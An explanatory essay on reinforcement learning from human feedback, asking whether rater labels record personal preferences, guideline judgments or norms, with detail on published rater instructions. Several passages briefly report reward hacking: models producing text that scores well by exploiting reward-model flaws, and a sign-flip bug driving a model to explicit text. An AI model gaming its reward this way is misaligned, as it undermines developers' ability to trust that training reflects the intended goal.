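# What human feedback data encodes: rater preferences, guideline judgments or norms

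## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known for its use in chatbots, trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This alone doesn't make it a good assistant, because the text people post online includes wrong answers, insults and unanswered questions. In RLHF, which follows this first stage, people compare responses the model has written, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher with the second.

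Most of the verdicts that researchers and companies usually call human preferences come from paid raters who compare responses under written guidelines. A rater who ticks "response A is better" may mean that they would rather receive A or that A does better under the guidelines, and the recorded answer is the same in both cases.

### One comparison, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL is just the name Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The response from GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as president at the time of the model's last update and suggests checking a recent source. The person chose the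 GPT-4 response. The resulting training example contains the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which one the person chose.

Developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write an ideal one, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to write. But a label records much less than the rater knew. Some developers also ask how much better the winner is, and Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this in its early work. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that the developers still reduced those grades to a winner and a loser before training. The label also shows only that the rater preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong. In the South African case, it doesn't show whether the person was rewarding the right name, the full sentence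 or the advice to check.

Engineers use the labels to train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score for the response. During training, the reward model scores both responses to a prompt and is adjusted so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. The size of the adjustment depends on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates the difference between two scores to the probability that each response is chosen. Because training uses only this difference, a score is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score.

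The reward model is trained on many thousands of comparisons so that it can score responses no person has read, but its scores are only a rough guide to what people prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that reward models agree with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time in the main published studies, compared with 50% for random guessing.

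In the last step, the language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. Without this penalty, training tends to produce text that is no better but scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

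OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became the standard one, illustrates the scale of data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of 40 contractors whom OpenAI chose with a screening test. The training data included demonstrations of good answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of responses to about 33,000. The reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the feedback there came from the reward model's estimate of what a rater would have chosen. The raters preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

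Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. Training makes each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and how far a response's probability has risen above its starting value serves as an implicit score. DPO uses the same kind of labels as methods with a separate reward model, so it is just as uncertain whether those labels record rater preferences, guideline judgments or norms.

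### Four readings of one label

A label can be read in at least four ways:

- The rater wants the chosen response. The label records a first-person preference: this is the answer they would rather get.
- The rater judges that the chosen response fits the guideline better, whatever they would like for themselves.
- The rater reports a norm, a standard of correct or acceptable conduct that they take some community or role to have.
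- The answer reflects nothing stable. The rater had no view, or put one together on the spot, and might have answered differently the next day or with the two responses in the opposite order.

On the South African question, it hardly matters which reading is right. Someone who asks for the president's name wants the correct one, any sensible guideline and most people would favor accuracy, and the same person would presumably make the same choice tomorrow. Much rating work is like this. The choice of reading matters when neither response is plainly better. Lambert's example in *The Nature of Preferences*, another chapter of the textbook, is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, where no fact settles which one should win.

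A hypothetical example shows how all four differ. A user wants a toast for a colleague who is retiring. Response A jokes that the colleague is old enough to have signed for the office's first fax machine. Response B is warm and has no jokes. The guideline requires raters to mark down humor about a person's age. Four raters compare the responses, and all of them choose B.

The first rater finds office jokes tiresome and would want B at their own party. The second laughs at the fax machine joke and would happily use it, but marks it down because the guideline requires it. The third skimmed the guideline and missed the rule, and has no feelings about the joke, but thinks most people in an office would wince. The fourth is near the end of a long shift and clicks whichever response is on the right. The dataset now contains four identical entries, with nothing to show which rater disliked the joke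 and which enjoyed it.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) considers the related question of what role a rater's judgment should have. In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. The second rater in the toast example has this role. In the evidence model, labels give the designers new information, either about plain facts or about what a community thinks. The third rater's label is evidence of what a community thinks. In the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are, much as a jury or a legislature does.

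A first-person preference doesn't necessarily carry authority, though Coyne suggests that asking a rater "which do you prefer?" can be an invitation to decide rather than a request for evidence. The first rater's dislike of office jokes is a legitimate preference, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI or anyone else to act on it. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority just from being a rater. A group might have some if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

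None of Coyne's three models accounts for the fourth rater. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that answers like this rater's are common on exactly the questions where developers most want human guidance, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people regularly answer questions on which they have no opinion. They place responses on a range. At one end are responses that reflect no preference. In the middle are preferences that people form during the task from whatever comes to mind, which still carry some information. At the other end are settled preferences, which stay the same over time and under different wordings and fit with what the person does elsewhere. They put many simple quality comparisons at the settled end, and the South African label would surely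 be among them.

### How "preference" got into machine learning

The word "preference" has a much longer history than the technique of training on human feedback. Lambert starts with the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), a French textbook that advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later held that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) made the first quantitative use of the idea. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single numerical scale, called utility, can represent them. This theorem is why it seemed reasonable to turn a preference into a number, though what philosophers mean by a preference is a separate matter.

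In classic reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and the algorithm searches for behavior that produces as much reward as possible. The term "reward" came from experiments on animal learning, and much of the mathematics came from control engineering, where a system has a measurable quantity to optimize, such as energy use, and a definite best value. Writing a reward function works well for backgammon but is much harder for a household robot, because nobody can write down exactly what helping around the house means.

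Comparisons offered an alternative to the numerical rewards used in earlier work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces "preference-based reinforcement learning" to 2011, when two groups independently proposed that an algorithm could infer its objective from judgments that one behavior is better than another. "Preference" mostly described the format of the data. It indicated that the feedback was relative but did not specify why the person had favored one behavior. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which researchers often cite as the beginning of RLHF, still used the older name. "RLHF" caught on from about 2021 and at first meant the same thing.

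By then the raters' work had changed a good deal. In the 2017 experiments, people judged things like how well a simulated robot was achieving its goal. InstructGPT's raters had pages of guidance on ranking responses by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Both kinds of judgment were called "preferences". Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course on RLHF, says that the field came to treat costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable although they are different things, and that human preferences are so unstable that it is not obvious a single number can represent them. With this in mind, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick use the term "reward model" because it is a target for optimization, and they do not want to imply that it accurately represents what people value.

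### What depends on the reading

Suppose a user next asks the toast-writing model for a merciless roast, including jokes about age, for a friend's fortieth birthday. The first rater would probably still pick the gentle version. The second would check the guideline for an exception when the user has asked for the jokes. The third would pick the harsh version because people at a roast expect it, and the fourth's choice would depend on the screen layout. The same label on the retirement toast is consistent with all four predictions. A reward model trained on that toast has only the text of A and B to go on, so it could as easily learn "avoid jokes" as "avoid jokes about age unless the user wants them".

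*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most labels are goodness-of-a-kind judgments, which assess how good a response is as an instance of something, such as a response that follows the user's instructions, rather than what would be good for the user overall. Reward models built on such labels can guide behavior reasonably well in the setting where the raters made them, but are unlikely to do so outside it.

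That argument rests on what the labels mean, and it probably overstates the problem for ordinary requests. If a developer adds some roasts to the training data, the reward model can learn the exception from them without anyone knowing what the raters had in mind. Training also carried over further than the narrowest reading would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its training data. However, following instructions is a standard that applies in many settings, so the result fits the guideline reading at least as well as the idea that the model had learned what people want. The choice of reading should matter most for requests unlike anything the raters saw.

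What the labels encode affects what a developer can claim about whom a model serves. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and OpenAI's own researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly. Even this narrower claim assumes that the labels record what the group preferred. If the contractors were mainly applying OpenAI's instructions, the model's priorities are those of whoever wrote the instructions. Replacing all 40 contractors with equally careful people would then change little, whereas it could change a lot if they were following their own tastes.

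Lambert, Gilbert and Zick asked in 2023 whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and Lambert still listed the question as open in a 2026 lecture. Outsiders have little data to test this with. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it.

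## What a preference is, and how it differs from a judgment

Whether raters report their preferences depends partly on what counts as a preference, which philosophers and economists disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from the fairly uncontroversial definition of a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it concerns what is better rather than what is the case, comparative because it ranks one thing against another rather than just calling something good, and subjective because it belongs to somebody. A rater who says "Response B is better than response A" could mean "B is better by my lights", which is a preference, or could be making a claim about the two responses that the rater thinks anyone should accept.

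### Total and partial evaluations

Everyday English uses the word "prefer" and its relatives more loosely. Hausman (2012) distinguishes four meanings in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the first chapter of *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, which has little to do with enjoyment. "Racial preferences" in hiring give some applicants better odds, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which one to bring.

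For economics, Hausman adopts the politician's sense of preference, provided that preferences are total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that take in every consideration the person thinks relevant. A partial evaluation ranks options by one criterion. Margaret Thatcher, for example, might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds while seeing a political advantage in strengthening the National Health Service. To reach a decision, she would have had to weigh these partial evaluations and arrive at a total one. Preferences in this sense can explain choices because, barring a slip, people choose whatever they rank highest once they have counted everything.

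By this definition, a guideline judgment is not a preference between two responses. The rater who enjoyed the fax machine joke but marked it down because of the guideline ranked the toasts by someone else's criterion. That ranking is at most a partial evaluation, and an unusual one. Thatcher presumably cared about both ideology and politics, but a rater need not care about the guideline's criteria at all, just as a dog-show judge can rank two poodles by a breed standard the judge considers silly.

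An overall verdict on two responses looks more like a total evaluation, but somebody has to decide how to combine the criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that no rule for turning partial rankings into a total one can meet four plausible conditions and also guarantee a complete and consistent order. The criteria alone don't determine how much weight each one gets. If a guideline tells raters to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, its author has already weighed the two, and the "overall" verdict covers the considerations that the author thought relevant.

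Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need a definition of preference like Hausman's, and that what Hausman has produced is a useful model of their theory. An engineer could likewise argue that reward models don't need a definition, since they fit the labels equally well whatever the labels mean. A definition is harder to do without when a developer claims that the trained model gives people what they prefer.

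### Preference as choice

On a much simpler view, every label is a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. If someone takes X when they could have had Y, they have revealed a preference for X. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view, but they still infer rankings from observed choices. RLHF fits this approach well, since a label is a choice between two responses. On this view, all four raters of the toast revealed a preference for B, including the one who was clicking on the right-hand side to get through a shift.

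Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticizes economists for inferring too much from people's choices. Under the revealed-preference definition, anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Economists then explain behavior by preferences that they have defined from that behavior. Sen grants that the theory isn't empty, because inconsistent choices would refute it. But inconsistency is hard to establish, since people like variety and their tastes may change between choices. Sen thinks the approach assumes too little, because there are other ways to find out what people want, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise in which the chooser's own welfare is only one consideration.

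The encyclopedia gives an example of a norm affecting a choice. Erna, a dinner guest, politely goes without fruit rather than take the last apple in the basket. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices break a basic rule of consistency, that adding or removing an option she wouldn't choose should make no difference, though they are reasonable. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" as different options.

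The same repair works for a rater who picks toast A under one guideline and toast B under another. If each option includes the guideline, as in "A under the first guideline" and "A under the second", the rater's choices are consistent again. But the reward model receives only the text of the two toasts, and the redefined options no longer give a preference between the toasts alone.

Sen's remedy was to separate two motives, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, quotes the main passages. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment, which "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". The post's examples of behavior that narrow self-interest cannot explain include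 telling the truth and working as hard as one can. Applying a rating guideline carefully when nobody is going to check would be another.

Sen proposed representing commitment with rankings of rankings. For example, someone may order the vegetarian dish because they wish they liked vegetarian food more, even though they would enjoy the lamb. Lambert cites a similar idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, that people have preferences about their preferences, which may make preferences impossible to measure. Sen was more hopeful, but thought researchers could never learn how much commitment matters from choices alone and would also need introspection and discussion. For RLHF, this would mean asking raters to explain their choices as well as recording them.

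In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) agrees with Sen in rejecting revealed preference but thinks one notion of preference is enough, provided that economists study the many things that shape it. Hausman counts commitment among those things, while Sen thinks it can conflict with a person's preferences.

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) attributed two sets of preferences to each person. Subjective preferences are the ones a person actually has, self-interested or otherwise. Ethical preferences are the ones they would have if they considered society impartially, as though they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Sen objected that the distinction gives no guidance when the two conflict.

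Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such a conflict. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories on request, but the same people might oppose it once they considered the law and the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "welfare preferences" for what people want for themselves and "all-things-considered preferences" for their view of what is best overall. "Elicited preferences" are whatever a training method collects. A rater who marks down a copied story because a guideline forbids copying has supplied an elicited preference but may hold neither of the other two. The rater may not hold an ethical preference in Harsanyi's sense either, because that is a person's own opinion about what would be best, and the rater may have no opinion about copyright.

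### A precedent in environmental economics

Economists had a similar difficulty with surveys about the environment. An unspoiled valley has no market price, so researchers ask people how much they would pay to preserve it, a method called contingent valuation. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on such surveys to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing markets*, sees the method as part of a longer history in which economists applied increasingly abstract ideas to increasingly intangible things.

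A household might say it would pay $50 to keep a mine out of a valley that none of its members will ever visit. An economist may take the $50 as the value of the untouched valley to that household. The philosopher Mark Sagoff treated such answers as opinions about what the community ought to do. *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics* (Sagoff, 1994) includes among its dogmas the beliefs that choices reveal preferences and that people always choose what they expect to benefit them. As the philosopher Keat explains Sagoff's view, environmental decisions should rest on the values people hold as citizens, not the preferences they have as consumers. Citizens can debate these values rationally, though no fixed procedure will settle the debate, and adding up what each household would pay leaves that debate out.

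Some evidence supports Sagoff's view. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a psychological study from 1993, asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health and the environment. Across 16 issues, average payments correlated highly with other measures of attitude, including a simple rating of the threat's importance. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had. Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade went further in 1999, arguing that stated payments are better understood as expressions of attitude than as economic preferences.

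The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, since people might well pay more to deal with whatever they think is important. The difference between human and natural causes is stronger evidence, although it was not large. A swimmer loses the same thing whether a company or a natural process poisoned the river, but someone judging a polluter has a reason to name a bigger sum. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann argue on theoretical grounds that people with moral motives may be valuing actions as well as outcomes. If so, there is no reason to expect their bids to follow the usual rules of consumer choice.

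Economists who defend the surveys reply that the motive doesn't matter. Carson, in *Contingent Valuation*, defines willingness to pay as the most a person would give up for an improvement, the sum that would leave their utility unchanged. By that definition, someone who would give up $50 on principle is willing to pay $50. Defenders also attribute many of the odd results to poor survey design. The point about motives seems right for cost-benefit analysis, which depends on what people would trade away, and it fits Hausman's view that preferences reflect everything a person cares about. But it doesn't establish that the $50 measures a benefit to the household.

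The same reply would be weaker for RLHF. Survey respondents at least have to say what they would give up, while a rater who picks B gives up nothing by not picking A. Survey respondents also get no document on how to decide what a valley is worth, which is roughly what a guideline gives raters. The case for treating answers as judgments is therefore stronger for guideline-based labels than for the environmental surveys.

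### The argument that raters judge by a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make that case. They think the usual description of RLHF is mistaken, and that developers have been aligning models with standards all along. Their argument has four steps:

1. Raters answer a question about how well an output meets certain criteria, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.
2. The answer is a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, not a verdict on what is good overall.
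3. If the answer expresses a preference at all, that preference derives from the standard.
4. So the labels are data from which a model learns the standard, and RLHF aligns models with the criteria for a role, such as that of an assistant.

The claim about what raters answer describes working practice, so it will be truer of some projects than others. It holds best where raters work from detailed guidelines, and less well where a developer simply asks people which response they like or gives a bare criterion like "helpful" that raters have to define themselves. If a guideline has no rule about jokes, the rating of the toast depends on the rater's sense of humor. Raters may also answer a different question from the one they read. Respondents in the 1993 study were asked about money and may have answered about importance. A rater asked about a standard could likewise answer with their own taste.

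Many verdicts are well described as judgments of goodness of a kind. A reader can call a summary excellent, for example, and have no use for it. The description suits truthfulness less well, because whether a response is true is largely a question of fact, and comparing responses on truth alone is hardly an evaluation. Verdicts on harm are also hard to classify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count them as goodness-of-a-kind judgments, many steps removed from anyone's overall welfare. But a rater who has to decide which of two answers would do more harm must think about who might read them and what might happen next, which comes close to asking which answer would be better all things considered. The verdict still isn't a first-person preference, but it may depend as much on the rater's moral views as on the guideline.

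Most preferences derive from something, so a preference that derives from the standard is still a preference. Someone who takes the train because flying causes more emissions is applying a standard, and does prefer the train. But that standard is the traveler's own, so they would still take the train if the airline announced that emissions no longer mattered. The rater who enjoyed the fax machine joke, by contrast, would switch to A if the developer dropped the rule about age jokes, without having changed their mind. The argument therefore holds only if the rater applies the standard solely because the job requires it. When a rater also believes in the rule, the label can record both a guideline judgment and a preference.

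Another objection, which is correct, is that total evaluations can already include norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality is a real preference that includes the norm. This also weakens Sagoff's contrast between citizens and consumers. On Hausman's definition, someone who opposes the mine on principle, and has taken everything else into account, prefers that there be no mine. So moral content alone cannot show that an answer is a judgment rather than a preference.

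The rater who follows the guideline does have a total preference, one that includes a sense of duty toward the job, but it is a preference for marking B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. "Prefers B to A" is incomplete in the same way, because this rater prefers to mark toast B but would prefer to read out toast A at a party.

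A paid rater's click also reveals a preference about the job, since the rater would rather mark B than risk losing the work. To infer a preference about toasts, a researcher would have to know what the rater expected the click to do. Philosophers who deny that preference is the same thing as choice rely heavily on this point, because what people choose depends on what they believe will follow. A rater who expected to hear the winning toast at their own party would have every reason to click on the one they wanted, while a rater who expects a payment, and perhaps a quality check, has more reason to click on the one a reviewer would pick.

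The conclusion goes a little further than the premises support. If labels are verdicts under a guideline, training moves the model toward the guideline as the raters understood it, but the guideline may not contain the right criteria for an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate an assistant's criteria, and instructions that a few employees write for contractors fall far short of that. Raters can also misapply the criteria. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model that learns from their verdicts on harm will almost certainly cause harm.

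### Telling a preference from a judgment

You can't tell a preference from a judgment by a single label, but three questions would distinguish them in most cases. Here are the answers for the four raters who chose B, the toast without the joke.

| Why the rater chose B | Would the answer change if only the instruction changed? | What could show that the rater was mistaken? | Who could overrule the answer? |
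|---|---|---|---|
| They would want B themselves (first-person preference) | No | The rater's own second thoughts | Nobody, though others may decline to act on it |
| B fits the guideline better (guideline judgment) | Yes | The text of the guideline | The guideline author |
| Most people in an office would wince at A (norm) | No | Evidence of how people in offices react | No single person |
| B was on the right (nothing stable) | No, unless the layout changed too | Nothing, as there was no view to get wrong | Nobody, for the same reason |

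A developer can test how much labels depend on an instruction by giving the same pair of toasts to two similar groups of raters, one with the rule against age jokes and one without it. The difference in how often the groups choose B shows roughly what share of the labels depends on the rule. The rule should appear without a reason, because a rater who reads that retirees often find such jokes hurtful may come to want the gentler toast instead of choosing it only to follow the rule. Even if a label stays the same without the rule, it isn't necessarily a preference. If a developer deleted a rule requiring accuracy, raters would still choose the correct name for South Africa's president, which they want anyway.

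People can be mistaken about their preferences too, because they misread a response or overlook a consequence. Hausman notes that total evaluations leave more room for mistakes than comparisons of enjoyment. Preferences and judgments differ in what corrects them. Someone who preferred B, rereads it and finds it dull corrects their own mistake. If a rater missed the rule about age, the guidelines show that the judgment was wrong, even if the rater still likes the joke.

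Overruling an answer means finding it wrong, which is different from outvoting it or refusing to act on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a chatbot that copies their work, however many users would enjoy the stories. The users would still have their preference after a veto. But if a rater applies a rule to friendly teasing and the guideline author says the rule was never meant to cover it, the rater's verdict was wrong and the developer can replace the label. Developers who check raters against gold labels, answers they have fixed in advance, are already treating those raters' answers as judgments, since it would make little sense to mark a preference as incorrect.

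## What written instructions ask raters to judge

The case for reading labels as guideline judgments is strongest when raters work from detailed instructions. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published the instructions for several landmark datasets. These documents predate today's chatbots, and companies may instruct raters differently now. Under most of them, raters judge by criteria that the researchers chose. They vary in how much raters must decide for themselves, such as what "helpful" means or how to weigh a small error against a clearer explanation.

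### Robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one "in which better things happen", or answered "tie" or "can't tell". A short guide told them what counted as better in each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its center to move to the right. If two clips were about level on that, contractors chose the one with the higher center. In the shooting game BeamRider, hitting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before rating it.

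The guide even covered points that few contractors could have had a view on. In a task called Reacher, a robot arm must hold a green dot close to a red one. Contractors were to rank an arm that was close for a while and far for a while below one that stayed at a medium distance throughout. If a game clip began after the player's character had died, they were to treat it as average play.

The guide gives two different instructions for the racing game Enduro. In the ordinary version, the good driver passes as many cars as possible and doesn't let any car pass. In "Enduro (even mode)", the good driver avoids passing or being passed and stays level with the other cars. A rater should therefore favor a clip of a car overtaking three rivals under the first instruction and reject it under the second, regardless of which clip they find more exciting.

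Under the even-mode instruction, the program learned to stay almost exactly level with moving cars for a large part of each game. The researchers answered the roughly 1,300 comparisons behind the published result, so it doesn't test how well contractors follow the instruction. Comparisons can evidently convey a goal that a rater has adopted only for the task.

Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with more reward under the task's own scoring. On most of the Atari games, human labels trained the learner about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. Since the program could do the contractors' job, they were presumably applying a standard. Human labels helped more in ordinary Enduro, where the learner rarely passed a car by chance and the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing one. They had understood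 the purpose of the instruction and applied it to cases the guide didn't mention, which took judgment but didn't depend on their tastes.

For tasks with no score, Christiano and colleagues start from a goal in ordinary language and ask a person how well the behavior fulfills it. The person is effectively making a guideline judgment, though the paper doesn't call it that.

### Stories and summaries

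Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In one task, raters read an excerpt from a book and had to choose the "most positive and happy" of four continuations, even if they preferred gloomy fiction. They considered the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events. In another task, they chose the most vividly descriptive continuation, counting only physical details.

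The instructions for the happiness task also required raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward whatever the reward model scored lowest. The text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening.

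Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the rule. Raters might have marked such text down anyway, so the accident doesn't show whether they were following the rule or their own tastes. But the task was nominally about happiness, so without the rule one would expect its opposite to be miserable text.

The instructions for judging summaries of news articles and Reddit posts were a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that isn't in the text. They didn't mention copying, and the trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still chose the models' summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles.

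The researchers had wanted something better than copying, and they offer two explanations for the result. One is that copying is the easiest way to avoid inaccuracy, which raters had instructions to penalize. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The other explanation is that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. This fits the finding that raters strongly preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary of it. A short guideline and a fast way of applying it are enough to explain the labels, though some raters may simply have liked the copied summaries.

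Comparing summaries was hard even for careful raters. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a rater could often see that one summary was inaccurate and another left out an important topic, but still had to decide which fault was worse. They found this difficult themselves and suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. Later projects such as DeepMind's Sparrow and Nvidia's HelpSteer had raters judge responses on separate rules or qualities.

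Much of the same OpenAI team worked on Reddit summaries again the next year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that they wanted summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and that they hired raters because they had limited capacity to make the comparisons themselves. This is almost exactly what Coyne calls the extension model, in which raters answer as the designers would.

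Their guideline listed six qualities:

- **Essence:** the summary represents the post well.
- **Clarity:** it is easy to read.
- **Accuracy:** it contains the same information as the post.
- **Purpose:** it serves the same purpose as the post.
- **Concision:** it is short and to the point.
- **Style:** it reads like the original.

Qualities higher on the list generally counted for more, but there were no firm rules for trading one against another. Raters were expected to learn how to do this "through practice and feedback". During training, they could see which summary the researchers had chosen for some of the pairs, and why. So raters had less freedom than the document suggests, because the researchers taught them how to weigh the qualities.

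The order of the list may have mattered, since concision came fifth and the trained models wrote longer summaries than people did. Length explained about a third of the larger feedback-trained model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues call the choice between brevity and coverage arbitrary, and someone who wanted a one-line summary could reasonably have ranked many of the pairs differently.

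Raters also scored some summaries from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, and the instructions left more to their judgment on some qualities than on others. On accuracy, a single unsupported statement, however small, limited the score to 5. On overall quality, raters could consider anything else they thought important. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to put less weight on fluency when scoring summaries of news articles, because the human-written summaries had started out as bullet points and the researchers didn't want them marked down for that. A rater who likes flowing prose would therefore have had to give it less weight on news articles than on Reddit posts.

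*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to whole novels. Its model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the full book. Raters were to judge summaries mainly on coverage, accuracy and coherence. A fourth criterion, abstraction, meant describing larger themes instead of listing events, and raters could decide how much it mattered. The instructions also included style rules, such as using the present tense and starting a new line when the scene changed.

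Raters comparing a short summary of a book with a long one might well favor the long one because it contains more. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues told raters to treat each summary's length as its "budget" and to choose the summary that used its budget better. They found afterward that length had no significant effect on quality. But the rule excludes a good reason for choosing the longer summary, which is that a reader may want to know more about the book.

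Another rule could reward an inaccurate summary. Raters had to judge each summary against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of earlier summaries. If an earlier summary had named the wrong murderer, raters following the rule should prefer a new summary that repeated the mistake to one that named the right character. The rule was an engineering compromise. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the original book when necessary, but their models could read only a limited amount of text at once, and consulting the book would have complicated the raters' work.

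### Helpful, truthful and harmless

InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed, from story ideas to requests for advice, so its criteria had to be broader. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave raters for the final evaluations defined three:

- **Helpful:** the response follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. It should use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask and avoid rambling. It shouldn't assume that "the president" means the American one.
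- **Truthful:** the response is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should correct the premise. Replying that the reason is "not totally clear" would be misleading.
- **Harmless:** the response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people. It also shouldn't damage property, the environment or institutions that human wellbeing depends on.

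For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outweighed helpfulness. A response could still rank higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as therapy or legal advice. When two responses were about equally helpful but had different flaws, the instructions told raters to rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, or to mark a tie if they couldn't tell.

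These rules set the order of the criteria but leave raters to decide what counts as "much" and "slightly". For borderline cases, the guidelines told raters to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task. Of all the questions in the guidelines, this one comes closest to asking for a first-person preference. If raters had judged the retirement toast under these instructions, which don't mention jokes about age, the one who enjoyed the fax machine joke could have chosen it in good faith.

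Even this question differs somewhat from asking raters which response they prefer. The rater has to imagine having someone else's task and getting help from a customer assistant, a role with its own standards. Many people who enjoy rude jokes from friends would be startled to get one from a bank's help desk. Raters also answer this question last, after trying the other rules.

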